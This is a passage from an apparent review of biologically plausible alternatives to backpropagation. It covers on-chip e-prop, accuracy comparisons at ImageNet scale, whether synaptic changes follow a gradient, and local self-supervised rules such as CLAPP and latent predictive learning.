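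For a simple spiking neuron, the eligibility trace is the surrogate derivative ψ times a fading record of the sending neuron's recent spikes. This resembles a biological plasticity rule, since it depends on the receiving cell's voltage and the timing of arriving spikes. But surrogate gradients only solve the problem that spikes have no useful derivative. Most large spiking networks combine them with backpropagation through time, which still requires a stored history of the network's activity and backward weights that match the forward ones.

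That combination has made it possible to train spiking networks on ImageNet. Spikformer and QKFormer, both trained with surrogate gradients, are spiking versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The best-known network that learns by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook published in 2015, reached 95% on MNIST. That is only a modest gain over the roughly 92% that Guerguiev and colleagues got on the same digits with a single layer of weights.

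The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rules, because Diehl and Cook's network also learned without labels and was far smaller and simpler than a transformer. But nobody has yet closed the gap by enlarging the spike-timing network, and Al Mubasher and Awad find that the spiking networks that scale depend on surrogate gradients instead of biological plasticity. Accuracy on ImageNet is therefore evidence that spikes can carry the necessary information, but not of how a brain would learn the weights.

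### Learning on the chip

Neuromorphic chips are processors designed around networks of spiking neurons. They place memory close to the circuits that compute, and a silent neuron can use little energy. Loihi 2, made by Intel, and SpiNNaker 2 are digital, while BrainScaleS-2 represents neurons with analog circuits. A chip can run a network that an ordinary computer has already trained, but its energy use then does not measure the energy needed for learning. In on-chip learning, the chip computes the weight changes itself.

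Memory is the main reason to use a local rule there. In a network of 1,000 fully connected neurons, backpropagation through time stores at least 1,000 new values at every step. E-prop needs only one fading record per sending neuron if the neurons are simple. If the neurons adapt, it needs one per synapse, or a million in total, which is as many values as backpropagation through time stores in 1,000 steps. E-prop therefore saves the most memory with long sequences and sparse connections. For a large, dense network and a short input, it can need more memory than backpropagation through time.

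Of the rules in this section, e-prop has the clearest record on such hardware. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* describes using it for online learning in recurrent spiking networks. *SENECA*'s designers implemented and benchmarked the calculation of e-prop's eligibility traces, the core of the algorithm, on their own digital neuromorphic processor. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* applies a variant to hardware that stores weights in the physical state of a material. There a spiking network learned robot arm movements from a single example, but earlier training had prepared it to learn quickly, so this was a less demanding test of the rule than learning from scratch.

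Claims about energy efficiency often aren't based on measurements of a chip that is learning. Bellec and colleagues describe their speech network as energy-efficient because no neuron fired more than 12 times per second. That firing rate comes from a simulation and does not account for the energy needed to update the traces. They also predicted in 2020 that e-prop would face no serious hurdle on neuromorphic chips. The later implementations support the prediction that e-prop can run on these chips, but how much energy it saves is a separate question.

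The energy savings that Ellenberger's group expects are also a projection. According to EBRAINS, the group and its partners at Yale are designing circuits that could implement the theory directly and learn with far less energy than current AI systems. The expected savings come from not having to move data between memory and processor. The simulations give some indication of how much imprecision a chip could tolerate. Random variation in the neurons' time constants did little harm, but accuracy on MNIST-1D declined once noise in the transmitted signals exceeded about 2%, and it fell by about 10% when the noise reached 10%.

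## How the alternatives perform on large tasks

A learning rule that saves energy on a chip is useful only if it can learn difficult tasks. A theory of how the brain learns must also account for difficult tasks, because people learn far harder things than reading digits. Until 2018, researchers had tested the alternatives to backpropagation almost entirely on small problems such as recognizing the handwritten digits in MNIST, where most performed nearly as well as backpropagation.

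### The 2018 tests

In July 2018 Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, compared backpropagation with feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They knew of no earlier test of biologically motivated methods on a dataset as hard as ImageNet. Their ImageNet network was locally connected, meaning that each unit received input from a small patch of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but had its own weights instead of sharing them with units at other positions. This is closer to the visual cortex, because nobody has found a way for separate neurons to keep their weights identical.

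On MNIST, the target propagation methods were only slightly worse than backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, one form of difference target propagation roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network but fell behind in a locally connected one. On ImageNet, backpropagation classified 28.6% of the test images correctly, feedback alignment 6.9%, and the best form of target propagation 1.7%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The architectures were chosen to suit difference target propagation, and the settings were tuned separately for each method, so the comparison did not unfairly favour backpropagation.

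In one study, direct feedback alignment could not run on ImageNet because the full network needed more memory than the graphics processor had. The method uses a separate feedback weight from every output to every hidden unit. With 1,000 outputs and about 150,000 units in the first hidden layer, that layer alone would have needed about 150 million feedback weights.

Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet. Four months later, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) argued for a more optimistic view in *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets*. Boeshertz and colleagues list Xiao and Chen's method among those that use sign symmetry, so it only partly avoids weight transport.

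### Results since then

The table shows top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the network's top prediction is correct. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The 2018 results are from Bartunov and colleagues, the 2025 results from Qi and colleagues, the June 2026 results from Kerjan and colleagues, and the October 2026 results from Lin and colleagues. The two feedback alignment results dated 2026 are from Boeshertz and colleagues.

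| Task | Network | Method | Accuracy (%) | Backpropagation (%) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Locally connected | Feedback alignment | 6.9 | 28.6 | 2018 |
| ImageNet | Locally connected | Difference target propagation | 1.7 | 28.6 | 2018 |
| ImageNet | 10-layer convolutional | Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 66.2 | 67.7 | June 2026 |
| ImageNet | 32-layer residual, 3 modules | Direct feedback alignment | 44.2 | 69.2 | October 2026 |
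| ImageNet | 32-layer residual, 3 modules | Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 61.3 | 69.2 | October 2026 |
| ImageNet | Small vision transformer, 3 modules | Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 66.3 | 73.6 | October 2026 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15-layer convolutional | Modified predictive coding | 53.0 | 53.2 | 2025 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18-layer residual | Feedback alignment with Muon and batch normalization | 24.3 | 50.0 | 2026 |
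| CIFAR-100 | 10-layer convolutional | Modified predictive coding | 72.0 | 71.3 | 2025 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5-layer convolutional | Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 69.9 | 69.9 | June 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32-layer residual, 16 modules | Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 50.5 | 68.0 | October 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer residual | Feedback alignment with Muon and batch normalization | 46.1 | 76.8 | 2026 |

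Kerjan and colleagues came closest to backpropagation on full ImageNet. Their top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 13.23%, against 12.20% for backpropagation. This was also lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. They used nudges in both directions, but with a single nudge in a random direction the error rose only to 14.02%.

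Qi and colleagues addressed the weakness they had found in deep predictive coding networks. Their method boosts the error when it first arrives at each layer, so that the small steps in which activity settles don't shrink it. The weight updates use the prediction from the forward pass, so each neuron has to store that prediction. Standard predictive coding reached 23% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with the 15-layer network. These changes, together with an adapted form of batch normalization (which rescales each unit's activity using its average over a batch of images), raised accuracy to 53%.

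On simple tasks, predictive coding can now train much deeper networks. Innocenti found that as networks get deeper, the energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so activity settles slowly. By rescaling the network, he trained more than 100 layers stably with little tuning. Kerjan and colleagues describe this work as reaching 128 layers on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. Neither task needs nearly that many layers, so the result is good evidence that training can remain stable at that depth but little evidence about whether the extra layers learn anything useful.

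### Language models and optical hardware

Cognizant's experiment with evolution strategies started from pretrained language models. In the largest test described here that started from random weights, Wang, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters by direct feedback alignment (*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, 2024). They called the scale a record for training on unconventional hardware.

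Their device uses light to multiply the output error by a random matrix. Tiny mirrors imprint the error on a laser beam, the beam passes through a material that scatters it in a complicated but fixed way, and a camera records the result. The material acts as the matrix, so no computer has to store the feedback weights that filled the memory in the 2018 experiment. The mirrors can only be on or off, so the researchers rounded each error to −1, 0 or 1 and sent the positive and negative parts separately. The rounding did no noticeable harm in their tests.

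Much of the training still used backpropagation. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and the optical signal replaced backpropagation only between them. The signal went directly to 330 million of the parameters, and ordinary backpropagation within each block carried it to the rest. The last block learned by backpropagation alone.

The language task was small. The model learned from film dialogue containing about 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas large language models train on trillions. It had almost 900 parameters for each token of training data. It could use only 24 tokens of context, because the number of optical operations grows with the length of the context. The model learned to write in the format of a script, but its lines lacked logical connections. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for backpropagation in the same configuration.

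Direct feedback alignment computed electronically reached about the same final loss as backpropagation under the same settings, while the optical version learned more slowly. But those settings were adopted for the optical method, and Wang and colleagues ran backpropagation separately with settings that suited it better. The experiment shows that random feedback can coordinate the blocks of a billion-parameter transformer well enough for it to learn something, but not that the method can train a competitive language model.

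### Why the comparisons mislead

The clearest example of a weak baseline comes from the same study, in which Wang and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 1.3 billion parameters to predict surface temperatures from greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. The optically trained network did much better than the one trained by backpropagation. Wang and colleagues explain that the optical signal arrives normalized, whereas backpropagation in such wide layers needs extra normalization and careful tuning, so settings chosen for the optical method can make backpropagation look unusually bad.

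In Boeshertz and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, feedback alignment reached 24.3% accuracy in the 18-layer network with both Muon and batch normalization. Backpropagation reached 40.0% without either and 50.0% with batch normalization, leads of about 16 and 26 points. Other choices can matter more than the learning algorithm. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Kerjan and colleagues raised accuracy from about 29% to 40% by changing the loss function, while their method and backpropagation differed by at most 0.2 points with either loss. Tuning the loss for only one algorithm could therefore create a gap unrelated to credit assignment.

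Differences between the algorithms often don't show up in small or shallow networks. In an AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-100, nonlinear direct feedback alignment reached 61.7%, slightly above backpropagation's 61.3%, but in the 32-layer network with separately updated modules, direct feedback alignment was more than 17 points behind. Results from deep networks can also mislead, because accuracy may come from layers that learn easily while the rest contribute nothing. The untrained blocks in Hao and colleagues' experiment are a good control for this, but few studies include one.

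These methods also need extra computation, which is easy to overlook. Kerjan and colleagues' five-layer network worked best when the number of settling steps equalled the number of layers. If the same holds for ten layers, nudging the output both toward and away from the target takes about 20 steps for each update, and each step passes signals forward and backward between neighbouring layers. Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. The extra computation matters less for a physical system that settles by itself, but Kerjan and colleagues do not know whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware.

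The main caution is that the methods near the top of the table perform well largely by approximating backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues found that equilibrium propagation worked even with a nudge strength of 0.0002, at which its updates nearly equal the gradient. Their networks also still rely on weight transport. In Qi and colleagues' method, the boost makes the effective step size 1 as the error first passes down the network, so each layer initially receives the same error as in backpropagation. Innocenti's thesis contains a theorem that his rescaled method converges to backpropagation in a limiting case.

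Lin and colleagues' ImageNet networks use backpropagation inside each of three modules, so their new feedback replaces it only at the two boundaries between modules. On CIFAR-100, dividing the 32-layer network into 16 modules instead of four lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 50.5%. Methods that use fixed random feedback throughout the network avoid weight transport completely, but they are far behind in every comparison in the table. The recent progress therefore shows that local computations can approximate the gradient well at ImageNet scale if the backward weights are right. It is much weaker evidence that a brain could do the same, because a brain would also need a way to obtain those weights.

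### What failure at scale says about brains

Bartunov and colleagues argue that a theory of cortical learning should handle difficult tasks. People learn complex skills that have little to do with their evolutionary history, which suggests that the brain has a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. A model should therefore be realistic in its behaviour as well as physiology. If its learning rule is too weak, adding more biological detail is unlikely to reveal much about the brain. If a plain network does well, the learning rule at least isn't what limits it. O'Reilly similarly requires a theory of the neocortex to approximate an algorithm known to scale.

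The opposing view is that ImageNet is an engineering test. Bartunov and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that someone might call poor scaling a "red herring". The tested networks lack a brain's several kinds of plasticity and its structure shaped by evolution, so they could fail for those reasons rather than because of their learning rules.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Backpropagation reached 36.1% on ImageNet in a convolutional network but only 28.6% in the locally connected one, so a more realistic architecture can hurt backpropagation too. Boeshertz and colleagues cite work showing that feedback alignment comes closer to backpropagation in wider networks, and the human cortex, with roughly 16 billion neurons, is far wider than any network in the table. But they add that the gap remains large in deep enough networks.

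The training data also differ. An image label gives only the correct class, and Bartunov and colleagues suspected that this is too little information for target propagation to compute useful targets for the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, adding 512 extra output units with random weights greatly improved the most affected version. An animal that predicts its surroundings would have much richer targets. The lack of information in labels cannot fully explain the failure on ImageNet, though, because the version that used the gradient to set the last hidden layer's target did almost as badly as the others.

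Still, every method in a comparison has the same architecture and data, so a missing ingredient explains the gap only if it would help the alternative more than it helps backpropagation. This happened in the experiments with feedback alignment. Adding Muon and batch normalization together raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the 18-layer network from 1.4%, barely above chance, to 46.1%, while backpropagation rose only from 71.9% to 75.2%. Brains also normalize their activity in various ways, so a learning rule's failure without normalization is weak evidence that it would fail in a brain. But even with both additions, feedback alignment was about 30 percentage points behind backpropagation.

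It is therefore reasonable to expect a complete theory of cortex to scale to large tasks, but a single failure to scale is a poor reason to reject one component of the theory. A large performance gap with backpropagation is most informative when it persists after researchers add features that a real circuit would have. Researchers have tried this by adding normalization to feedback alignment and richer outputs to target propagation, but they have not yet done so for most other alternatives on tasks as large as ImageNet.

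## Does the brain follow a gradient?

A learning rule's accuracy on ImageNet shows how powerful the rule is, but not whether a brain uses it. The idea that brains do gradient descent also covers several claims. The strongest is that the brain runs backpropagation, with errors travelling back from layer to layer and each neuron receiving the value that the algorithm prescribes. A weaker claim is that synaptic changes approximate the gradient by some other means, such as random perturbation or O'Reilly's comparison of prediction with outcome. Learning might also improve behaviour through synaptic changes that don't follow the gradient of any function. Prospective configuration contradicts only the strongest claim, since its weight changes still follow the gradient of an energy function.

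The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* suggests that gradient descent may be a uniquely efficient way to search very large spaces of weights. That is a reason to expect brains to approximate a gradient, but it doesn't indicate which mechanism they would use.

### Any small improvement points partly along the gradient

In 2023 Blake Richards and Konrad Kording gave a more general argument, in an article titled *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*. If synaptic changes are small and learning works, the changes must on average have a component along some gradient, even if the brain never calculates one. The derivation takes one line. For small changes Δw, the loss changes by

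ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δwᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight i. If the loss falls, this sum is negative, so the changes make an angle of less than 90° with the negative gradient.

The argument is correct but weak, because half of all possible directions pass the test. In the two-weight chain, the negative gradient is 2 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂. Suppose a rule raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.3. It moves w₂ the wrong way, and three times as far as w₁. But the inner product with the negative gradient, 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, is positive, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The angle between the change and the negative gradient is about 86°. A single successful step of weight perturbation in a network of 10,000 weights also passes, although the cosine of its angle with the negative gradient is typically 0.01.

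The argument also leaves the loss unspecified. *Beyond gradients* (Scott and Frank, 2024) proposes a form of plasticity for learning several tasks in sequence, in which changes need not align with the gradient of the current task. But they might still descend a broader loss that includes the earlier tasks. Without an independent reason to attribute a particular loss to an animal, almost any successful learning can count as descent on some loss.

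Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2026), in *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent*, turn the argument into a theorem. Natural gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw = −η M⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient and M is a table of numbers that assigns a positive cost to every possible change of the weights. If every synapse has the same cost and no two synapses interact, this is ordinary gradient descent. They prove that for any small update that lowers the loss, some M makes that update the steepest descent. Their recipe for M uses the update itself, so the theorem cannot count as evidence about brains. Every effective rule fits.

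Their analysis does provide a useful number, which is how uneven the costs have to be. With the most even M that works, the ratio between the most and least expensive directions is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

where ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient. The ratio is 1 for the exact gradient and about 6 at 45°. It is about 680 for the odd update to the chain and about 40,000 for the single perturbation step. Saying that a rule follows a gradient means little if it requires costs as uneven as these.

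### Rules that are the gradient of no function

A learning rule is the ordinary gradient of some function only if slightly strengthening synapse A alters the rule's update to synapse B by the same amount as equally strengthening B alters its update to A. Feedback alignment lacks this symmetry even in the two-weight chain.

Brains might fail it for a different reason, because the same local activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, model this by computing the gradient step and then reversing its sign at the synapses of some neurons. If the reversal affects w₂ in the chain, with its input of 1 and target of 2, the weights follow

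dw₁/dt = w₂ (2 − w₁w₂)  and  dw₂/dt = −w₁ (2 − w₁w₂)

Each weight's effect on the other's change is now equal in size but opposite in sign, so these equations are not the gradient of any function. They also keep w₁² + w₂² constant. From the usual starting point of w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, w₁ rises to 1.19 and w₂ falls to 1.69, where their product is 2 and the loss is zero. If w₁ starts at 2 and w₂ at 0.5, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 8.5 before falling to zero. But if the weights start at 0.5 and 1, their product can never exceed 0.625, so they circle forever and the loss never reaches zero.

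Larger networks can tolerate some reversed synapses. In linear networks with one hidden layer, Ninou and colleagues calculate that the zero-error solutions become unstable once more than half of the hidden neurons have reversed output synapses, and sometimes earlier. Reversed synapses onto the hidden layer are tolerable only if that layer is at least about three times as wide as the input. Beyond these limits, learning can become chaotic. In some nonlinear networks, reversals speed up learning by helping the weights leave regions where the gradient is nearly zero.

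This shows that a system can still learn when a minority of its synapses change in the wrong direction. The rule starts from the exact gradient, computed with weight transport, and then changes some of the signs, so it is not an alternative solution to credit assignment.

Curl descent is compatible with the claim that all effective learning is natural gradient descent, because M can differ from one set of weights to another. The theorem also allows temporary rises in the loss. If the loss is lower at the end of a period than at the start, the average loss over a moving window of that length is falling, and Shoji and colleagues apply their result to the average. An earlier version of their article, *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024), works this out for feedback alignment on MNIST and for a simple system that is not the gradient of any function. The apparent disagreement is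 therefore partly about words. The empirical question is how far synaptic changes depart from a specified gradient, and whether they do so consistently.

### What it costs to change a synapse

The cost of changing a synapse also matters for a brain that does descend a gradient. Ordinary gradient descent finds the change that lowers the loss most for a given sum of squared changes. Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, point out that nothing in neuroscience justifies this measure of size. Mirror descent is the general method that allows others. One version, exponentiated gradient, multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it:

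w ← w exp(−η g)

for a positive weight with slope g. For a negative weight, the sign in the exponent reverses.

In the chain, with a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ grows by 22%, from 0.5 to 0.61, and w₂ by 5%, from 2 to 2.10. Both weights rise by about 0.1, whereas ordinary gradient descent raises w₁ four times as much as w₂. The two updates use the same slopes but point about 30° apart. An experimenter who compared a brain's synaptic changes with the ordinary gradient could therefore find a mismatch even if credit assignment were perfect.

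Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies each weight by a positive factor, so weights never change sign and the method obeys Dale's principle automatically. Many small, independent multiplications add up on a logarithmic scale, so the weights should tend towards a log-normal distribution, with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. Several studies of cortical synapses have found roughly this shape. Cornford, Pogodin and colleagues report in *Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients* (2025) that the method learns better than ordinary gradient descent when only a few inputs are relevant or when the network loses synapses.

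Pogodin and colleagues developed a test for which distance measure learning uses, meaning how it measures the size of a weight change. The test doesn't require knowing the loss. If learning changes the weights only slightly, the changes should form a bell curve on the scale that matches the true distance measure, and usually not on other scales. They checked this by further training image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, and the test always recognized multiplicative updates. For the brain, they had only one measurement per synapse, the size of its dendritic spine (one of the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses) under an electron microscope. Those data fitted either exponentiated gradient or a quite different distance measure, depending on the assumed starting strengths.

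They still conclude that the data rule out the way ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a weight change, which seems too strong. If synapse sizes were log-normally distributed before learning and changed very little, adding small, normally distributed changes would leave the distribution almost as it was. Synapses also fluctuate in size when an animal isn't learning, and random multiplicative fluctuations could produce the same shape. The evidence favours multiplicative changes, but measurements before and after learning would be much more convincing. Even those would identify only the measure of size, because backpropagation, feedback alignment and three-factor rules can all be combined with the same measure.

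### Identifying the rule from recordings

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, describe an "explosion" of theories with relatively little experimental confirmation. One reason is that a theory can correctly predict the result of learning without describing how the brain reaches it. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that networks trained by gradient descent reproduce how neurons in a high-level visual area change after monkeys learn to recognize objects. But it adds that gradient descent may not mirror the biological mechanism, since any method that solves the task efficiently might end in a similar state.

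In 2020, Aran Nayebi and colleagues tested whether observing a network throughout learning would help identify its learning rule. They trained many artificial networks with different architectures, tasks and learning rules, including feedback alignment. They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from summary statistics of the weights or activity at several points during learning. The classifiers could distinguish the rules, even in architectures that were not in their training data. Activity was more useful than weights when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. The researchers suggested that repeated recordings from several hundred neurons might be enough. However, a classifier can choose only among the rules in its training set, and a brain differs from all the simulated networks in ways that could affect these statistics more than the learning rule does.

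Jacob Portes and colleagues proposed a more specific test in 2022, using brain-computer interfaces. To learn from an error in behaviour, a brain needs an estimate of how each neuron affects that behaviour. The estimate will be imperfect, so the resulting changes will be consistently biased away from the true gradient. Learning from a broadcast reward needs no such estimate, and its changes are noisy but unbiased. In an interface, the experimenter sets each neuron's effect on the cursor, so the true gradient is known and the recorded activity can be checked for a consistent bias. The test distinguished the two kinds of rule in simulated recurrent networks. Francioni and colleagues used a similar interface in mice and found opposite dendritic signals, which make it unlikely that the mice learned from a single broadcast reward alone. However, those signals tracked the change in the error, so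 they don't show that the synapses followed its gradient.

### Looking for gradients in human brains

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (May 2026), Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues at Meta AI looked for backpropagation's gradients directly in human brain recordings. They started from the proposal of Lillicrap and colleagues that feedback carries errors as changes in neural activity. If so, a model's gradients for an image should help to predict the brain's response to it. The gradients should match the response later than the model's forward activity does, and the match should move from higher brain areas to lower ones.

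The researchers used two existing datasets. One contains functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow with good spatial detail, from eight people who each saw thousands of natural scenes. The other contains magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields with precise timing, from four people who saw 22,500 images for 1.5 seconds each. The main model was a small version of DINOv3, which learns without labels by matching the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and the researchers also tested seven other vision models. For each model, they compressed the activity and the gradients, fitted a linear map from the result to the brain responses, and measured how well the map predicted responses to images left out of the fit.

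Gradients from all eight models predicted both kinds of recording. They also improved on predictions from forward activity alone, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. The order was wrong for backpropagation, however:

| Signal from DINOv3 | Match across cortical areas | Match over time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward activity | Deeper layers matched areas farther from the primary visual cortex (correlation 0.35) | Deeper layers peaked later |
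| Gradients | Deeper layers matched areas closer to the primary visual cortex (correlation −0.27) | All layers peaked together, at the same time as the last layer's forward activity |

If each area received the error for its own layer, the gradients should have followed the same spatial order as the forward activity but the reverse order in time. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn through fundamentally different mechanisms, even if they end up with similar representations.

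The data do not support such a broad conclusion. Nobody was teaching the participants anything about the images. The MEG participants kept their eyes still while the images appeared, and the fMRI participants had to judge whether they had seen each image before. Their brains may have been computing errors about something else, or very small errors. A brain that uses backpropagation would give the same result as one that never does if its teaching signal were absent or unrelated.

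The gradients also came from the models' own losses, such as DINOv3's disagreement with a copy of itself. For three models trained to classify images, the researchers instead used a loss based on how well an image matched a caption. A gradient depends on the loss and on the current weights and errors, so two networks that both use backpropagation can have different gradients for the same image. A useful control would replace the brain with a second artificial network trained by backpropagation on another loss. If the method failed to recover the backward order there, its failure in people would be weak evidence against backpropagation in the brain.

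The positive result is just as hard to interpret. A gradient is a complicated function of the image, so it may predict brain activity only because it contains visual information that the compressed forward activity lacks. The spatial trend is also weak. Its correlation of −0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between areas.

Even taken at face value, the simultaneous peaks are evidence mainly against theories in which errors travel back one layer at a time in a separate phase. Direct feedback alignment sends the error to every layer at once, and some dendritic theories have no separate backward phase. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI and MEG cannot resolve signals in individual layers of the cortex or at synapses, where many theories place the error. Their result is modest evidence against layer-by-layer backpropagation in a separate phase, and very little evidence about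 whether synaptic changes approximate a gradient.

The match between models and brains may also be one-sided. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 that models predict neurons in the macaque visual cortex better than those neurons predict the models' units. A model can therefore contain features that the recorded neurons lack and still score well on the usual test. Gradients depend on all of a model's features, so they could fail to match a brain because the representations differ, whatever learning rule the brain uses. Raugel and colleagues tested only predictions from model to brain.

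### Measurements that would separate the claims

To test for backpropagation itself, experimenters would need to study neurons that affect behaviour only through other neurons. Suppose they weakened the synapses from one such neuron onto an output neuron while keeping the output error the same. Under exact backpropagation, the output neuron's contribution to the first neuron's teaching signal would shrink immediately and in proportion. With learned feedback it would shrink gradually, and with fixed random feedback or a broadcast reward it would not shrink.

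To test whether the brain follows an approximate gradient, researchers need a task with a known loss, a circuit model good enough to calculate the gradient, and the strengths of many synapses before and after learning. They could then measure the angle between the actual changes and the gradient under several assumptions about how difficult each synapse is to change. They need many synapses because unrelated changes also align somewhat with the gradient by chance. With 100 synapses, the chance cosine is typically about 0.1, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.5 would stand out, but the cosine produced by a very noisy rule would not.

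Experimenters could test whether learning descends any function by applying the symmetry test to pairs of synapses. They would artificially strengthen one synapse, measure how this alters learning at the other, and then do the reverse. Unequal effects would be inconclusive, because descent with multiplicative changes can also produce them. But if each synapse's learning rate depends only on its own strength, descent on any loss requires the two effects to have the same sign. Consistently opposite signs, as in curl descent, would therefore be strong evidence against descent.

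## Learning from unlabelled experience during development

Most tests of whether a brain follows a gradient require a known loss, but nobody sets one for much of what a young animal learns. Human infants understand very few words until they are about eight months old, yet by then they have spent months looking at faces, furniture and pets. If their visual cortex is lowering a loss during that time, the loss has to come from the input.

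### Objectives without labels

Learning that takes its targets from the data in this way is called self-supervised. A network can predict its raw input, such as the next frame of a video, and predictive coding and O'Reilly's thalamic theory both use sensory signals as targets in roughly the same way. But a network that predicts raw input must account for every detail, including the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, even though most of that detail is useless for recognizing the tree.

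The alternative is to predict the network's own responses. Two successive views of a dog differ in almost every pixel, but both show the same dog, so a useful response should stay the same. This objective has a trivial solution. Take a single unit with response wx to an input x. The penalty for changing its response from one moment to the next is

½w² [x(t+1) − x(t)]²

and a weight of zero removes the penalty for any input. The unit then responds identically to dogs, cats and darkness. In a whole network this is called representational collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by pushing apart the responses to unrelated inputs, which are known as negative samples. Other methods require each unit's response to keep varying.

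### Which objective fits visual cortex?

One way to compare learning objectives is to train a network on each and see how well its units predict recorded neurons. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) describes this comparison for V1, V4 and IT, three successive stages of the primate object-recognition pathway. It reports that networks trained by a contrastive method to tell individual images apart predicted the neurons as well as networks trained on category labels, and better than networks that reconstructed their input, predicted the next frame or added colour to grey images. Contrastive networks trained on video from infants' head cameras did somewhat worse, but still predicted the neurons.

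Networks trained with the contrastive objective also develop some of the brain's specialization. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in networks trained without labels. Those units predicted responses in the corresponding regions of human visual cortex, and disabling them impaired recognition of the matching category. The best model of mouse visual cortex in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* was a shallow self-supervised network with low-resolution input. It reached 90% of the ceiling set by the consistency between animals, compared with 56% for a deep network trained on labels. The two networks also differed in depth and input resolution, so labels explain at most part of the gap.

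Supervised and self-supervised networks match primate data equally well. This supports self-supervision as a model of how animals learn, because animals don't receive category labels. But it is little evidence about how synapses change, because these networks were trained by backpropagation.

### CLAPP

Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, turned a contrastive objective into a local rule called CLAPP. The rule relies on eye movements. While the gaze rests on a moving object, successive inputs come from that object, until a saccade (a rapid jump of the gaze) brings a different one into view.

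Within each layer, lateral connections carry the activity of a moment ago to the neurons' apical dendrites, where it acts as a prediction pᵢ of neuron i's present activity rᵢ. The layer's score is

u = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ

and its loss is max(0, 1 − u) while the gaze rests and max(0, 1 + u) after a saccade. If u is 0.4, the loss is 0.6 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the weights should change to raise the score in the first and lower it in the second. The main part of the weight change is

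Δwᵢⱼ = γ pᵢ f′(hᵢ) xⱼ

where hᵢ is the neuron's summed input and xⱼ the activity of the sending neuron. The factor γ is positive while the gaze rests, negative after a saccade, and zero once the score is above 1 or below −1 respectively. All neurons in the layer share γ, but each has its own pᵢ. The teaching signal is therefore specific to each neuron without any error neurons, and it does not have to travel down from higher layers. A second term of the same form corrects the weights that produced the earlier activity.

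The dendrite has to hold its prediction until the next moment's activity arrives. Illing and colleagues think this is realistic, because dendritic activity can last 50 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 10 milliseconds in the soma.

The researchers tested the rule on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabelled photographs. The network viewed each image as a sequence of patches, and a switch to another image stood in for a saccade. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its responses. The classifier reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for an untrained network and 79.1% when backpropagation trained the whole network on a nearly identical objective. Accuracy rose with each layer up to the fifth, which plain Hebbian rules rarely achieve. The lack of credit assignment between layers caused most of the shortfall relative to backpropagation. On speech and video, the researchers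 used a version that compares many samples at once, because the fully local rule would have taken too long on video.

CLAPP also needs a signal that reverses the sign of plasticity across a whole area within a fraction of a second. Saccades send strong signals through the visual system, but nobody knows whether any of these signals has that effect.

### Latent predictive learning

Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, avoid the reversal by doing without negative samples. For a neuron with activity r and summed input h, their rule is

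dwⱼ/dt = η xⱼ f′(h) [−dr/dt + (λ/σ²)(r − r̄)]

Here r̄ is the neuron's recent average activity, σ² is the variance of that activity, and λ sets the balance between the two terms in the brackets.

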